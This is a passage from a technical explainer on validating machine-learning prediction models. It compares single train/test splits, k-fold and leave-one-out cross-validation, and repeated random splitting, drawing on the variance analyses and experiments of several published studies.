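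The spread that An and colleagues found is about what ordinary chance error would produce. For one typical split of the meningioma data, they calculated a 95% confidence interval for the test AUC of 0.724 to 0.919. That corresponds to a standard error of 0.05, close to the 0.045 they observed across splits. Reshuffling therefore reveals error that any small test set has, but only part of it, because every split used the same 258 patients. Patients from another hospital would have added further variation. The study covers only two tasks, which the researchers call an arbitrary choice. It also cannot fully separate the effect of task difficulty from that of sample size, since the harder task had more patients.

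Newer studies have found similar ranges with other methods. Kucukakcali, Akbulut and Sarici (2026), in *Comparison of Internal Validation Strategies for Estimating Machine Learning Model Performance*, predicted one-year mortality in 165 patients with liver cancer. Their 80/20 split left 33 test patients, of whom 13 had died. They repeated the whole process, including tuning, on six different splits. The AUC of a random forest ranged from 0.731 to 0.892, and two other tree-based methods varied even more. No later split gave a higher score than the first for any of the three methods. Chance could explain this, since the first of six random splits is the most favorable one time in six. But a paper based on that split alone would have reported an AUC of 0.892 for a random forest that averaged 0.792.

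*Classification of recurrence status after surgical treatment of chronic subdural hemorrhage* kept the model's settings fixed over 20 splits, so only the division of patients and the resulting fit changed. The test AUC still ranged from 0.640 to 0.804, with an average of 0.707, close to the original result of 0.688. *Noninvasive prediction of microvascular invasion in hepatocellular carcinoma using a fusion model* reports 200 splits of 147 patients. The average AUC on the held-out patients was 0.938, and the middle 95% of results ran from 0.846 to 1.000. The study takes this as evidence of a stable model. The model does seem good, but a single split could have made it look anywhere from decent to perfect.

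*RadiomiX for Radiomics Analysis* applied the same check to published models, rerunning each on ten splits. The AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.783 and from 0.78 to 0.748 for two lung-nodule models, and from 0.85 to 0.764 for a model classifying response. If the published splits had been typical draws, each score would have been about as likely to rise as to fall, and all three would have fallen by chance one time in eight. The results are therefore only weak evidence that the original scores benefited from selection.

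### Arguments for and against a single random split

Medical statisticians have argued against the single random split for years, and Steyerberg wants researchers to stop using it to validate prediction models. Steyerberg's *Validation in prediction research* calls independent validation in tiny samples, such as ten patients with three events, "merely window-dressing", and asks for at least 100 events and 100 non-events. At the trauma trial's death rate, a 30% test set would reach 100 deaths only if the whole dataset had about 2,200 patients.

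Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Developing clinical prediction models*, and Collins and colleagues both argue that splitting a small dataset leaves too few patients to build a reliable model and too few to test it. With a large dataset, they say, overfitting is slight, so the score on the training data is already close to the truth and a split adds little. Both also warn that researchers may redraw the split until they like the result. Collins and colleagues add that researchers are wrong to call the test set "independent" when it comes from the same source as the training set.

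In *Split-Sample Model Validation*, Harrell (2017) considers splits unreliable below about 20,000 subjects, though the threshold is lower if the outcome is easy to predict. He also points out that a procedure that selects its own predictors may choose different ones from each training set. A single split then tests what he calls "an example model", whereas resampling tests the process that produced it.

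The argument about large datasets holds for a regression with 14 predictors, which cannot memorise thousands of patients. But a random forest or a large neural network can fit even a very large training set almost perfectly, so its training score may remain far too high. Such models still need held-out data, and a single split of a very large dataset gives a precise score. Collins and colleagues accept a single split for models that take too much computation to retrain many times, provided that the training and test sets are both very large.

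The most practical argument for a single split is that it needs only one training run. Eve and colleagues note that repeated training is especially burdensome for large language models and other deep neural networks. Single splits also remain common where retraining would take little compute. Eve and colleagues cite an analysis of 10,963 healthcare studies using machine learning, fewer than 14% of which reportedly used cross-validation, though some of the others may have had separate test data.

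A single split is also easy to audit. An outside party can keep the test labels private and score the finished model once, as competition organisers do, and readers can check that no test example was used in training. With resampling, every example is used for training at some point, so readers must trust that the researchers repeated every step of model building in each round.

The main statistical argument for a split is that it evaluates a specific model. Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*, point out that a researcher can give users a particular model along with an estimate of how well that model performs. This advantage disappears if the researcher then refits on all the data, as Efthimiou and colleagues recommend. To preserve it, the team would have to deploy the classifier trained on 160 examples. On the assumed learning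 curve, that would lower accuracy by 0.4 points, a small loss in exchange for having tested the model it deploys.

Pan and colleagues also found that a model's score on its own test set is not always the best estimate of its performance. In one experiment they took 300 rows from a bicycle-rental dataset, split them into training and test sets, and trained a random forest to predict hourly rentals. They used the other 17,079 rows to measure the forest's true error. When the test set was small, the average score of forests trained on 40 other random splits was closer to this true error than the forest's own test score, because a score from a few dozen examples is very noisy. The forest's own score tended to be closer when the test set was large and the training set small.

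### Choosing the test fraction

Most researchers hold out 20% or 30% by habit. Attempts to calculate the best fraction disagree widely, mainly because they optimise different things.

One way to choose the split between training and test data is to minimise the variance of the estimated error, as *Optimality of Training/Test Size and Resampling Effectiveness of Cross-Validation Estimators* (2015) does. The best split depends on the loss, but in several common cases it is half for training and half for testing, and training on the usual 70% to 80% of the data raises the variance substantially. This criterion ignores that a model trained on half the data is weaker.

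*Test Set Sizing Via Random Matrix Theory* (2021) goes further. For linear regression, it finds that the best training set grows only in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the total number of examples. A rough argument gives the same power. Suppose that training on m examples leaves the model's error above the best achievable level by c/m, and that chance error in the score has variance v/(N − m). The sum of the squared bias and the variance,

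c²/m² + v/(N − m),

is smallest when m³ = (2c²/v)(N − m)². When N is large, m therefore grows as N^(2/3). If N increases a thousandfold, the training set should grow only a hundredfold, and nearly all the data should go to testing. On the slower 1/√m curve assumed for the team, the best share stays roughly constant instead. Dubbs (2025), in *Test Set Sizing for the Ridge Regression*, obtains nearly the same split for ridge regression, a version of linear regression that shrinks its coefficients to limit overfitting. Dubbs calls the goal "integrity", meaning that the measured error should be as close as possible to its theoretical value. Neither result is a recipe for building the best model.

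McAlinn and Takanashi (2025), in *Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation*, count the quality of the model as well. Their analysis covers models that predict a number and are scored by squared error. They first remove the *irreducible noise*, the part of the outcome that no model could predict, whose variance is σ². What remains is the model's own expected squared error, E(t), which rises with the number of test examples t because fewer are left for training. They choose the t that minimises this error plus the variance of its measurement:

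E(t) + 4σ²E(t)/t

The second term follows from a short calculation. If a prediction misses the predictable part of an outcome by d, and the noise adds ε, the squared error is d² − 2dε + ε². Subtracting the noise term ε² leaves d² − 2dε, which has variance 4σ²d² for a given d. Averaging over t independent test examples divides the variance by t. This result is exact when the noise is symmetric and has the same variance for every example. For skewed noise, McAlinn and Takanashi prove only an upper bound, which is four times as large.

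To estimate E(t), they measure the loss with one example, a fifth of the data and half the data held out, then draw a smooth curve through the three points. On 4,177 abalone, shellfish whose age the models predict from body measurements, holding out half the data instead of one example raised a linear model's squared error only from 4.94 to 4.96, but raised a random forest's from 4.64 to 5.06. The forest's error depends more on the amount of training data, so its test set should be smaller.

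The table gives their best test-set sizes for five datasets as shares of the data. Each cell lists the shares for assumed noise of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, in that order. A dash means the assumed noise was larger than the model's measured error, so the assumption could not be right.

| Dataset | Examples | Linear model | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servo motor response | 167 | 4%, 10%, 13% | 3%, 7%, – |
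| Diabetes progression | 442 | 4%, 10%, 30% | 5%, 9%, 16% |
| Concrete strength | 1,030 | 4%, 11%, 29% | 2%, 3%, 7% |
| Abalone age | 4,177 | 5%, 11%, 23% | 3%, 6%, 11% |
| Income | 32,561 | 5%, 13%, – | 4%, 6%, – |

A 20% test set was larger than the calculated optimum in 24 of the 27 usable cases. The optimal test set always grew with noise, and it was smaller for the random forest than for the linear model in every comparison except diabetes at the lowest noise level. McAlinn and Takanashi advise holding out 5% to 10% of the data in low-noise settings such as controlled experiments, and 20% to 50% in noisy ones such as surveys. Flexible models usually need a smaller test set. Noise and flexibility therefore have opposite effects when a flexible model is fitted to very noisy data, and for this case McAlinn and Takanashi recommend calculating the optimum or trying a range of splits.

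The method requires the analyst to supply σ², which can't be determined from the data alone. The best split also changes with the units of measurement, because recording age in months instead of years multiplies σ² by 144. McAlinn and Takanashi therefore suggest standardising the outcome first and reporting how the best split changes over a range of noise levels. The calculation needs at least three rounds of cross-validation, one of them leave-one-out, which takes a lot of computation for large models.

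The formula also leaves out part of the uncertainty in a real score, because an analyst can subtract only the average noise in the test outcomes, not the actual noise in each one. If the noise follows a bell curve, this adds 2σ⁴/t to the variance, which can be larger than the term in the formula when the model is good and the data are noisy. Including it would favour larger test sets. All five datasets also involve predicting numbers, so the percentages do not carry over directly to the team's right-or-wrong classifier.

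How many examples the team should hold out depends on which model it will use. If it deploys the model trained on the remaining examples, a larger test set makes that model worse, which is a reason to hold out 10% or 20%. If it refits on all 200 examples, the split affects only the score, and on the assumed curve about half the data should go to testing. Even then the combined error is 4.2 points, because the score depends on only about 112 answers and the other 88 examples are never tested.

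## How does k-fold cross-validation work, and what does it estimate?

K-fold cross-validation tests a learning procedure on every example in a dataset without scoring any model on an example it was trained on. With 200 examples and five folds, the team would proceed as follows.

1. Shuffle the examples and cut them into five parts, or folds, of 40.
2. Set the first fold aside, train a classifier on the other 160 examples, and count how many of the 40 it gets right.
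3. Start again from scratch with the second fold set aside, then the third, the fourth and the fifth.
4. Average the results.

Each round must repeat the whole learning procedure, including any tuning. Suppose the five classifiers get 32, 34, 29, 33 and 32 answers right. The fold scores range from 72.5% to 85%, and the cross-validated accuracy is 160 out of 200, or 80%. For any loss L, the cross-validated error is

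(1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f₋ᵢ(xᵢ))

where xᵢ is the input of example i, yᵢ is its label, and f₋ᵢ is the model from the one round that held example i out.

As with a single split, the team will probably refit on all 200 examples and use the cross-validation score as an estimate of that model's accuracy. Under the learning curve assumed earlier, the score is on average 0.4 points lower than the refitted model's accuracy with five folds and 0.2 points lower with ten.

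Leave-one-out takes this to its limit, with 200 folds of one example each. Each of the 200 fits uses 199 examples, so the shortfall almost disappears. The split also doesn't depend on shuffling, because there is only one way to divide 200 examples into 200 parts. Holding out every possible pair instead quickly becomes impractical. It takes 4,950 fits for 100 examples, according to *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), and would take 19,900 for the team's 200.

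### Folds with equal class shares

Random splitting can distribute the classes unevenly across folds. Berrar (2024) gives an example of 100 cases, 80 positive and 20 negative, split into ten folds. A random fold of ten has about a 10% chance of containing no negative cases, so on average about one of the ten folds would have none. Stratified folds keep the class proportions equal, so each has eight positives and two negatives.

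Folds with uneven class proportions also bias the score, because every example that goes into the test fold leaves the training set. Kohavi (1995), in *A Study of Cross-Validation and Bootstrap for Accuracy Estimation and Model Selection*, shows this with a dataset of 150 iris flowers, 50 from each of three species. His classifier ignores the measurements and always predicts the most common species in its training set, so it would be right a third of the time on new flowers. In leave-one-out, removing a flower leaves 49 of its own species and 50 of each of the others, so the classifier always predicts a wrong species and scores 0%. Single splits with a third of the flowers held out averaged about 22%. Ten stratified folds would give the correct 33.3%, because every training set would hold 45 flowers of each species. Stratification can't fix the problem in leave-one-out, since a fold of one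 example contains only one class.

The effect is milder on real data. Kohavi found that stratified folds gave less pessimistic estimates than random ones. On a vehicle-recognition dataset, stratification raised the estimated accuracy by 2.8% with two folds and by 1.9% with five.

### Averaging folds or pooling predictions

Averaging accuracy across five equal folds gives the same number as computing the fraction correct over all 200 examples. For AUC the two methods differ, because AUC compares pairs of cases.

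Suppose that half of the team's 200 examples are positive. Averaging fold scores means computing an AUC within each stratified fold, from 20 × 20 = 400 pairs, and taking the mean of the five, which uses only 2,000 of the 10,000 possible pairs. Pooling puts all 200 predictions into one ranking and uses all 10,000 pairs, but four-fifths of them involve scores from two different models. If one of the five models gives higher scores to everything, its negatives will outrank positives from other folds, although no single model ranked them wrongly.

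Pooling held-out scores across folds distorts AUC most in leave-one-out cross-validation. With 100 positives and 100 negatives, a model that always outputs the share of positives in its training set gives each held-out positive a score of 99/199 and each held-out negative a score of 100/199. Every positive ranks below every negative, so the pooled AUC is 0, while the model's true AUC is 0.5.

Averaging the AUC within folds avoids this problem, but with more folds, fewer positive-negative pairs fall in the same fold. O'Connell and Speiser show that losing these pairs adds variance, which grows with the number of folds and is larger for rare outcomes. In their simulations, the AUC varied less with five folds than with ten at each of 250, 500 and 1,000 examples. Leave-one-out gives no within-fold AUC because no fold contains a pair. Leave-pair-out holds out each positive-negative pair in turn,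 which would take the team 10,000 fits. Paired k-fold splits the positives and the negatives into five folds each and holds out every combination of one positive fold and one negative fold. This takes 25 fits, and a single model still scores both members of each pair.

### The ten-fold habit

O'Connell and Speiser trace k-fold cross-validation to papers by Mervyn Stone in 1974 and Seymour Geisser in 1975. The habit of using ten folds owes much to work on decision trees. CART, a tree-building program from 1984, used ten folds to decide how far to prune a tree. Kohavi later gave the number wider support with more than half a million runs of a decision-tree learner and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier.

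He used six real datasets and one with random labels. To check the estimates, he trained on samples from each dataset and measured accuracy on the rest. Estimates from two and five folds were clearly pessimistic, those from ten were reasonably good, and those from twenty were almost unbiased. He recommended ten stratified folds even when there is enough computing power for more.

Kohavi made that recommendation for choosing between models, where he was willing to accept some bias in exchange for lower variance. He also picked datasets on which accuracy was still improving at 100 examples, which makes small numbers of folds look worse than they would on datasets with flat learning curves.

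### Why dependent tests still help

The five fold scores are not independent, because any two models share 120 of their 160 training examples and every example that tests one model also trains the other four. Averaging the scores still gives a steadier result than a single split, and O'Connell and Speiser's theory makes it possible to calculate how much steadier.

They give each example two weights. The test weight v is the example's share of all the test results, and the training weight w is its share of all the training. In a single 160/40 split, each test example has v = 1/40 and w = 0, and each training example has v = 0 and w = 1/160. In five-fold cross-validation, every example takes one test and helps to train four models, so both of its weights are 1/200. To a first approximation, the variance of the score is

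σ_V² Σv² + σ_T² Σw² + 2γ Σvw

Here σ_V² measures how much examples differ in difficulty when a model is tested on them, and σ_T² measures how much they differ in their effect on models trained on them. The covariance γ between difficulty and training effect is positive if difficult examples also tend to make models worse when used for training.

For the single split, the formula gives σ_V²/40 + σ_T²/160. For five folds, it gives (σ_V² + σ_T² + 2γ)/200, so the σ_V² term, which comes from testing, is a fifth as large.

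This approximation is the leading part of an exact formula that holds at every sample size. The exact formula adds terms for pairs of examples, triples, and so on, to cover effects that examples have only jointly. For instance, two similar outliers might shift a model only when both are in its training set. Each term depends on how the data is split only through counts of how often examples appear in the same training set or one is used to test a model trained on another, and on the learning procedure, metric and data source only through constants.

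O'Connell and Speiser checked the formula on simulated data, using a smoothing method whose constants they could calculate. Across 51 combinations of metric, splitting scheme and sample size, the measured variance was between 0.992 and 1.060 times the prediction when they included the pair terms. The prediction from the leading part alone was off by as much as 23%.

The test weights add up to 1, as do the training weights, so any deviations from 1/n must cancel out. These deviations add a term to the leading part of the variance that is itself a variance and therefore cannot be negative. The equal weights in k-fold thus give the smallest leading variance of any scheme that trains on the same number of examples. Independent random splits have a larger leading variance because, by chance, some examples land in the test set more often than others. The next section measures this increase.

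The effect of the dependence varies with the metric. If a model is trained to minimise the same loss used to score it, as when logistic regression is scored by log loss, σ_T² and γ vanish in large samples. Five-fold cross-validation is then about as precise as 200 independent tests. Classifiers are not usually trained to maximise accuracy directly, so the team cannot count on this precision when estimating accuracy. In the simulation, the training terms made up 45% of the leading variance for the Brier score, the squared error of a predicted probability.

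### Does leave-one-out have a high variance?

Statistics courses have long taught that leave-one-out has little bias but high variance. Efron and Tibshirani (1997) wrote that cross-validation is nearly unbiased but "can be highly variable". Raschka gives the textbook explanation that the n training sets are very similar. If 200 models are nearly identical, they tend to make the same errors, so averaging their results reduces the variance little. *Rademacher upper bounds for cross-validation errors with an application to the lasso* (2020) repeats the claim that variance rises with the number of folds, citing a 2001 textbook.

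O'Connell and Speiser call this argument misleading, and the team's numbers show why. Two test results vary together to the extent that their models share training examples. In leave-one-out, any two models share 198 of their 199 training examples. In five-fold cross-validation, two models share only 120 of 160, but examples in the same fold are tested on the same model, so their results share all 160. Averaged over all pairs of test results, the covariance due to shared training is about σ_T²/200 in both cases. Using fewer folds makes the models less alike but tests each model on more examples, and the two effects cancel. The γ part cancels in the same way.

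To a first approximation, the variance does not depend on k. Kohavi proved in 1995 that if removing a fold does not change a model's predictions, the variance of the cross-validated accuracy p is about p(1 − p)/n for any number of folds, and he reported almost no change in variance when he varied the number. The result can fail if the learning procedure's settings depend on the size of the full dataset, as when a penalty chosen for 200 examples is applied unchanged to training sets of 160.

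The smaller terms favour leave-one-out. With five folds, the score depends slightly on which examples share a fold, whereas leave-one-out has only one possible split. It has the smallest variance of any k-fold scheme provided that the variance due to the draw of the data does not rise as training sets grow, which O'Connell and Speiser consider the normal case. In their simulation with 250 examples, the variance for squared error and for the Brier score fell steadily from two folds to five, to ten and to leave-one-out. If a further condition on how pairs of examples interact also holds, a team that can run 200 fits does better with one leave-one-out run than with twenty runs of ten-fold cross-validation.

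They also give an exception, a model that predicts an event's probability by averaging the event's frequency in the training set with 75%. If the true probability is between about 42% and 50%, the variance of the model's cross-validated Brier score rises with the training size, so leave-one-out is no longer the best choice.

More importantly, the result that k makes no difference at first order requires the joint effects of several examples to be small. This holds for procedures whose predictions shift only a little when one example changes. It can fail for procedures whose predictions change abruptly, or whose prediction at any point depends on only a few training examples. Arlot and Celisse (2009) note in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* that warnings about leave-one-out's variance often concern unstable procedures of this kind.

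The early experiments that Kohavi reviews had mixed results. In 1983, Efron found leave-one-out unacceptably variable, particularly in small samples, and a 1993 study of a rule-learning program also found high variability. But in 1992, Breiman and Spector found that leave-one-out had low error in regression experiments with 60 and 160 examples, although ten-fold cross-validation was better for choosing between models.

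### Worst cases

Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2025), in *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error*, analyse a case in which leave-one-out really is unreliable. Their learning procedure is Kohavi's classifier that always predicts the commonest label, and the labels are fair coin tosses. The true accuracy is always 50%. They prove that the mean squared error of the cross-validated score is

(k − 1)/k × C + 1/(4n)

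where C is the covariance between the scores of two folds, for which they give an exact formula. The table applies it to 200 examples and takes the square root to get a typical error. The bias column uses the assumed learning curve from earlier, which belongs to a different and better-behaved classifier.

| Folds | Training examples per fit | Bias on the assumed learning curve (points) | Typical error on coin-toss labels (points) |
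|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | −1.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 160 | −0.4 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 180 | −0.2 | 5.5 |
| 200 (leave-one-out) | 199 | −0.01 | 12.4 |

A test on 200 independent examples would have a typical error of 3.5 points. Most of leave-one-out's error comes from the roughly 5.6% of such datasets that contain exactly 100 examples of each label. On those, as with the irises, leave-one-out reports an accuracy of 0%. A single label in this example gives almost no information about whether the classifier will be right, so σ_V², σ_T² and γ are all practically zero. All of the variance comes from the joint effects that the first-order result leaves out.

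Another example from Nachum and colleagues requires many folds. The labels follow a hidden linear rule in arithmetic that wraps round at a prime number q, and the learning procedure picks at random among the rules that fit its training data. Suppose the rule has 170 unknown coefficients. With fewer than 170 training examples, many rules fit, and the one picked is almost certainly wrong, matching the true rule on only one input in q. With well over 170, usually only the true rule fits. Five-fold cross-validation on 200 examples would train on 160 and give an estimated accuracy near 1/q, although the model refitted on all 200 would almost always be perfect. Ten-fold cross-validation would train on 180 and give the right answer. Nachum and colleagues conclude that no number of folds is best for every procedure and every source of data.

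They also prove limits on what cross-validation can guarantee without assumptions about the data. For any procedure that picks the rule with the fewest mistakes on its training set, there is a data distribution on which the mean squared error of k-fold cross-validation is at least of order √k/n, compared with 1/n for a separate test set of n examples. The proof uses data in which every input is identical and each label is a coin toss, so the procedure must predict the majority label in its training set.

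For some procedures the limit is worse, of order k/n, the same order as for a single test fold of n/k examples. This result comes from a classifier that adds up the training labels, divides by the square root of the fold size, rounds down, and predicts 1 for every example if the result is odd and 0 if it is even. With large folds of m examples, the covariance between two fold scores is about 0.042/m. The variance of a single fold score is at most 0.25/m, so at least a sixth of that variance remains however many folds of that size are averaged. The classifier is impractical, but it shows that averaging over folds does not always improve the estimate much.

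The team's classifier is right about 80% of the time. If its classes are balanced, it has found a real pattern, and adding or removing one example should rarely overturn all its predictions. Five or ten stratified folds are a sensible choice. They bias the estimate by a few tenths of a point on the assumed learning curve, but they protect against the collapse in estimated accuracy that leave-one-out can produce when classes are nearly equal in size. A learning curve that is still steep at 160 examples would be a reason to use more folds.

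### Which model the score describes

Whatever the number of folds, the team will want to know how well the score describes the one classifier it deploys. Bates and colleagues answer this exactly for ordinary least squares with squared-error loss, when the outcome is a linear function of the features plus normally distributed noise of constant variance. They prove that, for given feature values, the cross-validated error is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error.

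The fitted model's true error depends on the training outcomes only through the estimated coefficients. The cross-validated error does not change if the analyst adds a linear function of the features to all the outcomes, because every fold's fit shifts by the same function and every prediction error stays the same. The analyst can therefore subtract the fitted model from the outcomes without changing the cross-validated error. This leaves the residuals, the differences between the observed outcomes and the fitted values, so the cross-validated error is a function of the residuals alone. With normal noise, the estimated coefficients and the residuals are independent once the features are fixed, so the two errors are also independent.

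Bates and colleagues describe a consequence for two teams that have the same features but separately measured outcomes. If each team fits a model and cross-validates it, the second team's score estimates the error of the first team's model as well as the first team's own score does.

They tested the theory in simulations with 100 observations and 20 independent, normally distributed features, drawing 2,000 sets of outcomes for each set of features. As predicted, the ten-fold cross-validation estimate was closer to the average error of models fitted to fresh outcomes than to the error of the model actually fitted. According to standard least-squares formulas, if the noise variance is 1, the fitted models' true errors average about 1.25 and typically vary by 0.09, while the cross-validated estimate varies by about 0.2. Using the estimate for the particular model instead of the average therefore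 increases its typical error by only about a tenth.

A low cross-validated error suggests that the procedure works well on data from this source, but in this setting it gives no evidence about whether this particular model is better or worse than those the procedure usually produces. The theorem also covers leave-one-out, bootstrap estimates, and single splits followed by refitting, so none of these helps. Estimating the deployed model's own error requires either fresh labelled examples or deploying a model that was scored on data it never trained on.

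The theorem is proved only for least squares with this kind of noise, so it does not strictly apply to the team's classifier. Bates and colleagues cite earlier work that found only a weak relation between cross-validated scores and the error of the fitted model. They also show that the correlation between the two errors tends to zero when the features are normally distributed and their number grows in proportion to the number of observations, even if the features vary from one dataset to the next. With a fixed number of features, the distinction shrinks as the number of observations grows.

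## How much do repeated splits add?

One run of five-fold cross-validation tests each of the team's 200 examples once. The team can then add more splits in two ways. In repeated k-fold, it reshuffles the examples into five new folds, runs cross-validation again and averages over the runs. In repeated random splitting, also called Monte Carlo cross-validation, it draws 40 random examples for testing, trains on the other 160, then draws again from all 200.

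Random splits are independent of one another, so the team can choose any test fraction and stop after any number of splits. But they use the examples unevenly. After five random splits, about 66 of the 200 examples (0.8⁵, or 33%) have never been in a test set, while others have been in two or three. After 20 splits, only about two remain untested.

### The part that shrinks and the part that stays

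Suppose the team averages K scores from random splits. Each score has the variance of a single split, σ². Any two scores have a covariance τ, because both come from the same 200 examples. The variance of their sum contains K variances and K(K − 1) covariances, and dividing by K² gives the variance of the average:

σ²/K + τ(K − 1)/K

Nadeau and Bengio (2003) gave this formula in *Inference for the Generalization Error*. It holds for any learning procedure and any loss. Adding splits shrinks σ²/K towards zero, but the variance never falls below τ.

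To estimate τ, they start from the overlap between test sets. Two random test sets of 40 share eight examples on average, a fifth of each. If a score depended only on which examples were in the test set, and not on which ones trained the model, the correlation between two scores would equal the test fraction t. Then τ = tσ², and the variance of the average is

σ² × (t + (1 − t)/K)

With a test fraction t of 0.2, the team's standard error from a single split is 6.3 points. Five splits reduce it to 3.8 points, ten to 3.3 and twenty to 3.1. With unlimited splits it would fall to 2.8, the standard error of a single test on 200 examples. Random splitting could therefore match a test set at most 1/t = 5 times as large as one split's, which is all the data the team has.

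Under the same assumption, five-fold cross-validation reaches 2.8 points in five fits because its test sets do not overlap. Five random splits have 1.8 times the variance of one five-fold run, 20 have 1.2 times and 200 have 1.02 times. Their variance is higher because they test some examples more often than others.

The assumption is not always right. O'Connell and Speiser show that the correlation approaches t in large samples if the procedure minimises the same loss used to score it. Otherwise, the correlation can be higher or lower than t.

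### Measuring the gain

By this formula, splitting more than 1/t times seems hardly worthwhile, since the variance is already within a factor of two of its minimum. Eve and colleagues tested this experimentally. They define the *sample gain* of K splits as how many times larger a single test set would have to be to match the precision of the K-split average. With a gain of 5, the average is as precise as one model's score on five times as many test examples.

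Measuring the gain takes far more data than a small study has, so they carved small studies out of large datasets. Each run had three sets of examples:

- The *study set* plays the part of the team's 200 examples. They split it at random up to K times, with 20% for testing, and trained a new model each time.
- The *benchmarking set* is so large that a model's score on it is practically its true performance. Subtracting this from the model's score on its own test set gives the error of that split.
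- The *outer set* supplies extra test examples for the model from the first split, to show how the error of a single split shrinks as its test set grows.

They repeated this with many fresh study sets and compared the variance of the errors.

| | Simulated regression | PatchCamelyon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Predict a number from five features | Detect cancer in images of lymph-node tissue | Predict a review's rating, from 1 to 5 |
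| Benchmarking set | 100,000 | 244,912 | 600,000 |
| Training examples per split | 1,000 in the main runs | 24 to 800 | 1,000 or 3,000 |
| Fresh study sets | 1,000 | 50 in most runs | 50 |
| Splits of each | 200 | 20 | 20 |

The simulations compared four procedures: ridge regression, ExtraTrees (an average of 200 randomised decision trees), a neural network with one hidden layer of 32 units, and ridge regression on 50 randomly generated features. The image and review experiments fine-tuned larger pretrained networks. The table gives the gains with 1,000 training examples in the simulation and on Yelp, and with 400 on PatchCamelyon. The top row gives the formula's result for t = 0.2.

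| Data | Procedure | 5 splits | 10 splits | 20 splits | 200 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, t = 0.2 | any | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Simulated | Ridge regression | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| | ExtraTrees | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| | Small neural network | 3.3 | 5.0 | 6.8 | 9.9 |
| | Random features | 3.6 | 6.6 | 8.6 | 14.8 |
| PatchCamelyon | DenseNet121 | 4.7 | 5.4 | 7.8 | |
| | MobileNetV2 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 7.6 | |
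| | WideResNet101 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 11.1 | |
| | ViT-B/16 | 5.9 | 7.2 | 8.6 | |
| Yelp | BERT | 3.7 | 6.1 | 7.4 | |
| | XLM-RoBERTa | 3.6 | 8.6 | 11.1 | |
| | Qwen3-0.6B | 2.9 | 5.6 | 6.1 | |

Ridge regression and ExtraTrees follow the formula almost exactly, but the other procedures exceed its maximum of 5. The gains on real data are rough estimates. For example, the 95% interval for each gain of 11.1 runs from 7.9 to 16.7. In simulations by Eve and colleagues, such intervals based on 50 study sets contained the reference value only about 90% of the time, and the estimated gains were typically 3% to 14% too high.

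### Why some gains pass the ceiling

With random features, a gain of 14.8 on test sets of 250 is equivalent to about 3,700 test examples, three times the size of the whole study set. This is possible because each split produces a new model, and different models can be wrong about different examples.

Suppose 160 of the team's 200 examples are so easy that every model gets them right, and the other 40 are so hard that every model gets them wrong. Testing an example again with another model then gives no new information, so the ceiling of 5 holds. At the other extreme, suppose each new model has an 80% chance of getting any given example right, independently of the earlier models. Every retest then adds new information, and the average keeps getting steadier however often the same examples are reused.

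Real procedures lie between these extremes. To place them, Eve and colleagues take the examples that two splits both held out and calculate the correlation between the two models' losses on them. Multiplying this correlation by t gives the *redundancy*, w. With w in place of t in the variance formula, the gain is

K/(1 + (K − 1)w)

and its ceiling is 1/w. If two of the team's models had a loss correlation of 0.5, w would be 0.1 and the ceiling would be 10. Twenty splits would give a gain of 6.9.

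After three splits, the average redundancy in the simulation was 0.18 for ExtraTrees and 0.065 for the neural network. From these values, the formula gives gains of 4.5 and 8.9 for 20 splits, while the measured gains were 4.3 and 6.8. The measured gains were lower partly because the formula ignores that an example in one split's test set may help train another split's model. Nobody can estimate the effect of this link between splits from the study set alone.

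Tuning can raise the gain, because a search may choose different settings in each split. A grid search inside each training set raised the neural network's gain after 20 splits from 6.8 to 14.2. Grid search did not raise the gain for ExtraTrees, where it chose nearly the same settings every time.

### Deciding when to stop

Calculating the redundancy requires no extra data or training, so a researcher can do it after a few splits and then decide whether to continue. Eve and colleagues recommend doing so after three splits, or after five for a more stable estimate. They tested the rule in a preregistered simulation of 243 combinations of data, training size and procedure, and sorted the runs into thirds by their redundancy after three splits.

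No run in the highest third by redundancy reached a gain of 10 after 20 splits. In the lowest third, 34% of runs reached a gain of at least 7, compared with about 2% in each of the other thirds. High redundancy is therefore a good reason to stop splitting, while low redundancy means only that more splits may help. Most of the large gains came from single decision trees, so the results are weaker evidence about other procedures.

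The rule works for accuracy, squared error and other measures that average a loss over examples, but not for AUC. It is also noisy on small test sets. Any two of the team's test sets would share about eight examples, so three splits would provide only about 24 comparisons.

### New splits or new training runs

Neural network researchers often keep one split, retrain several times with different random starting weights, and average the scores. This removes less noise than repeated splitting because the test examples stay the same. If the team's 40 test examples happen to include too many hard cases, every retrained model will score too low.

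Eve and colleagues compared retraining on a fixed split with drawing a new split for each fit, using 20 fits per approach and 100 training examples. Drawing new splits raised the gain from 1.0 to 3.9 for ridge regression, from 1.0 to 3.8 for ExtraTrees, from 2.1 to 6.7 for the neural network and from 2.3 to 9.3 for random features. Ridge regression is deterministic, so its 20 fits on a fixed split are identical. For the other procedures, retraining on a fixed split can average out only the errors that change from fit to fit, which made up 55% of the evaluation noise for the neural network and 65% for random features.

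### Very small datasets

Repeated splitting also helped in simulations with 5 to 100 training examples, but it helped less with the smallest training sets. Going from 5 to 20 splits multiplied the gain by 1.1 to 2.0. After 20 splits, the gain was only 2.2 to 4.0 with 5 or 10 training examples, but it reached 10.5 for random features with 100. In a tiny dataset, each example strongly influences the models trained on it, which increases the dependence between splits that the redundancy formula leaves out.

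With 24 PatchCamelyon images for training and six for testing, gains after 20 splits ranged from 8.1 to 20.6 across four networks and three measures. These figures are very uncertain. One of the networks performed no better than chance, so a high gain for that network meant a steadier measurement of its poor performance.

### Ranking two procedures

More splits can also change which procedure looks better. With 3,000 training reviews from Yelp, BERT's average accuracy was 0.6 points higher than XLM-RoBERTa's. XLM-RoBERTa was more accurate on most splits, but some of its training runs failed badly and pulled its average down.

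A single split put BERT first in only 24% of 50 runs, and in at most 18% with a larger test set. The larger test set did not help because it measured one pair of models more precisely, and in a typical pair XLM-RoBERTa really was better. Averaging 20 splits put BERT first in 56% of runs because the average included some of the failures. The improvement over 24% is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0025), but 56% is still not much better than guessing.

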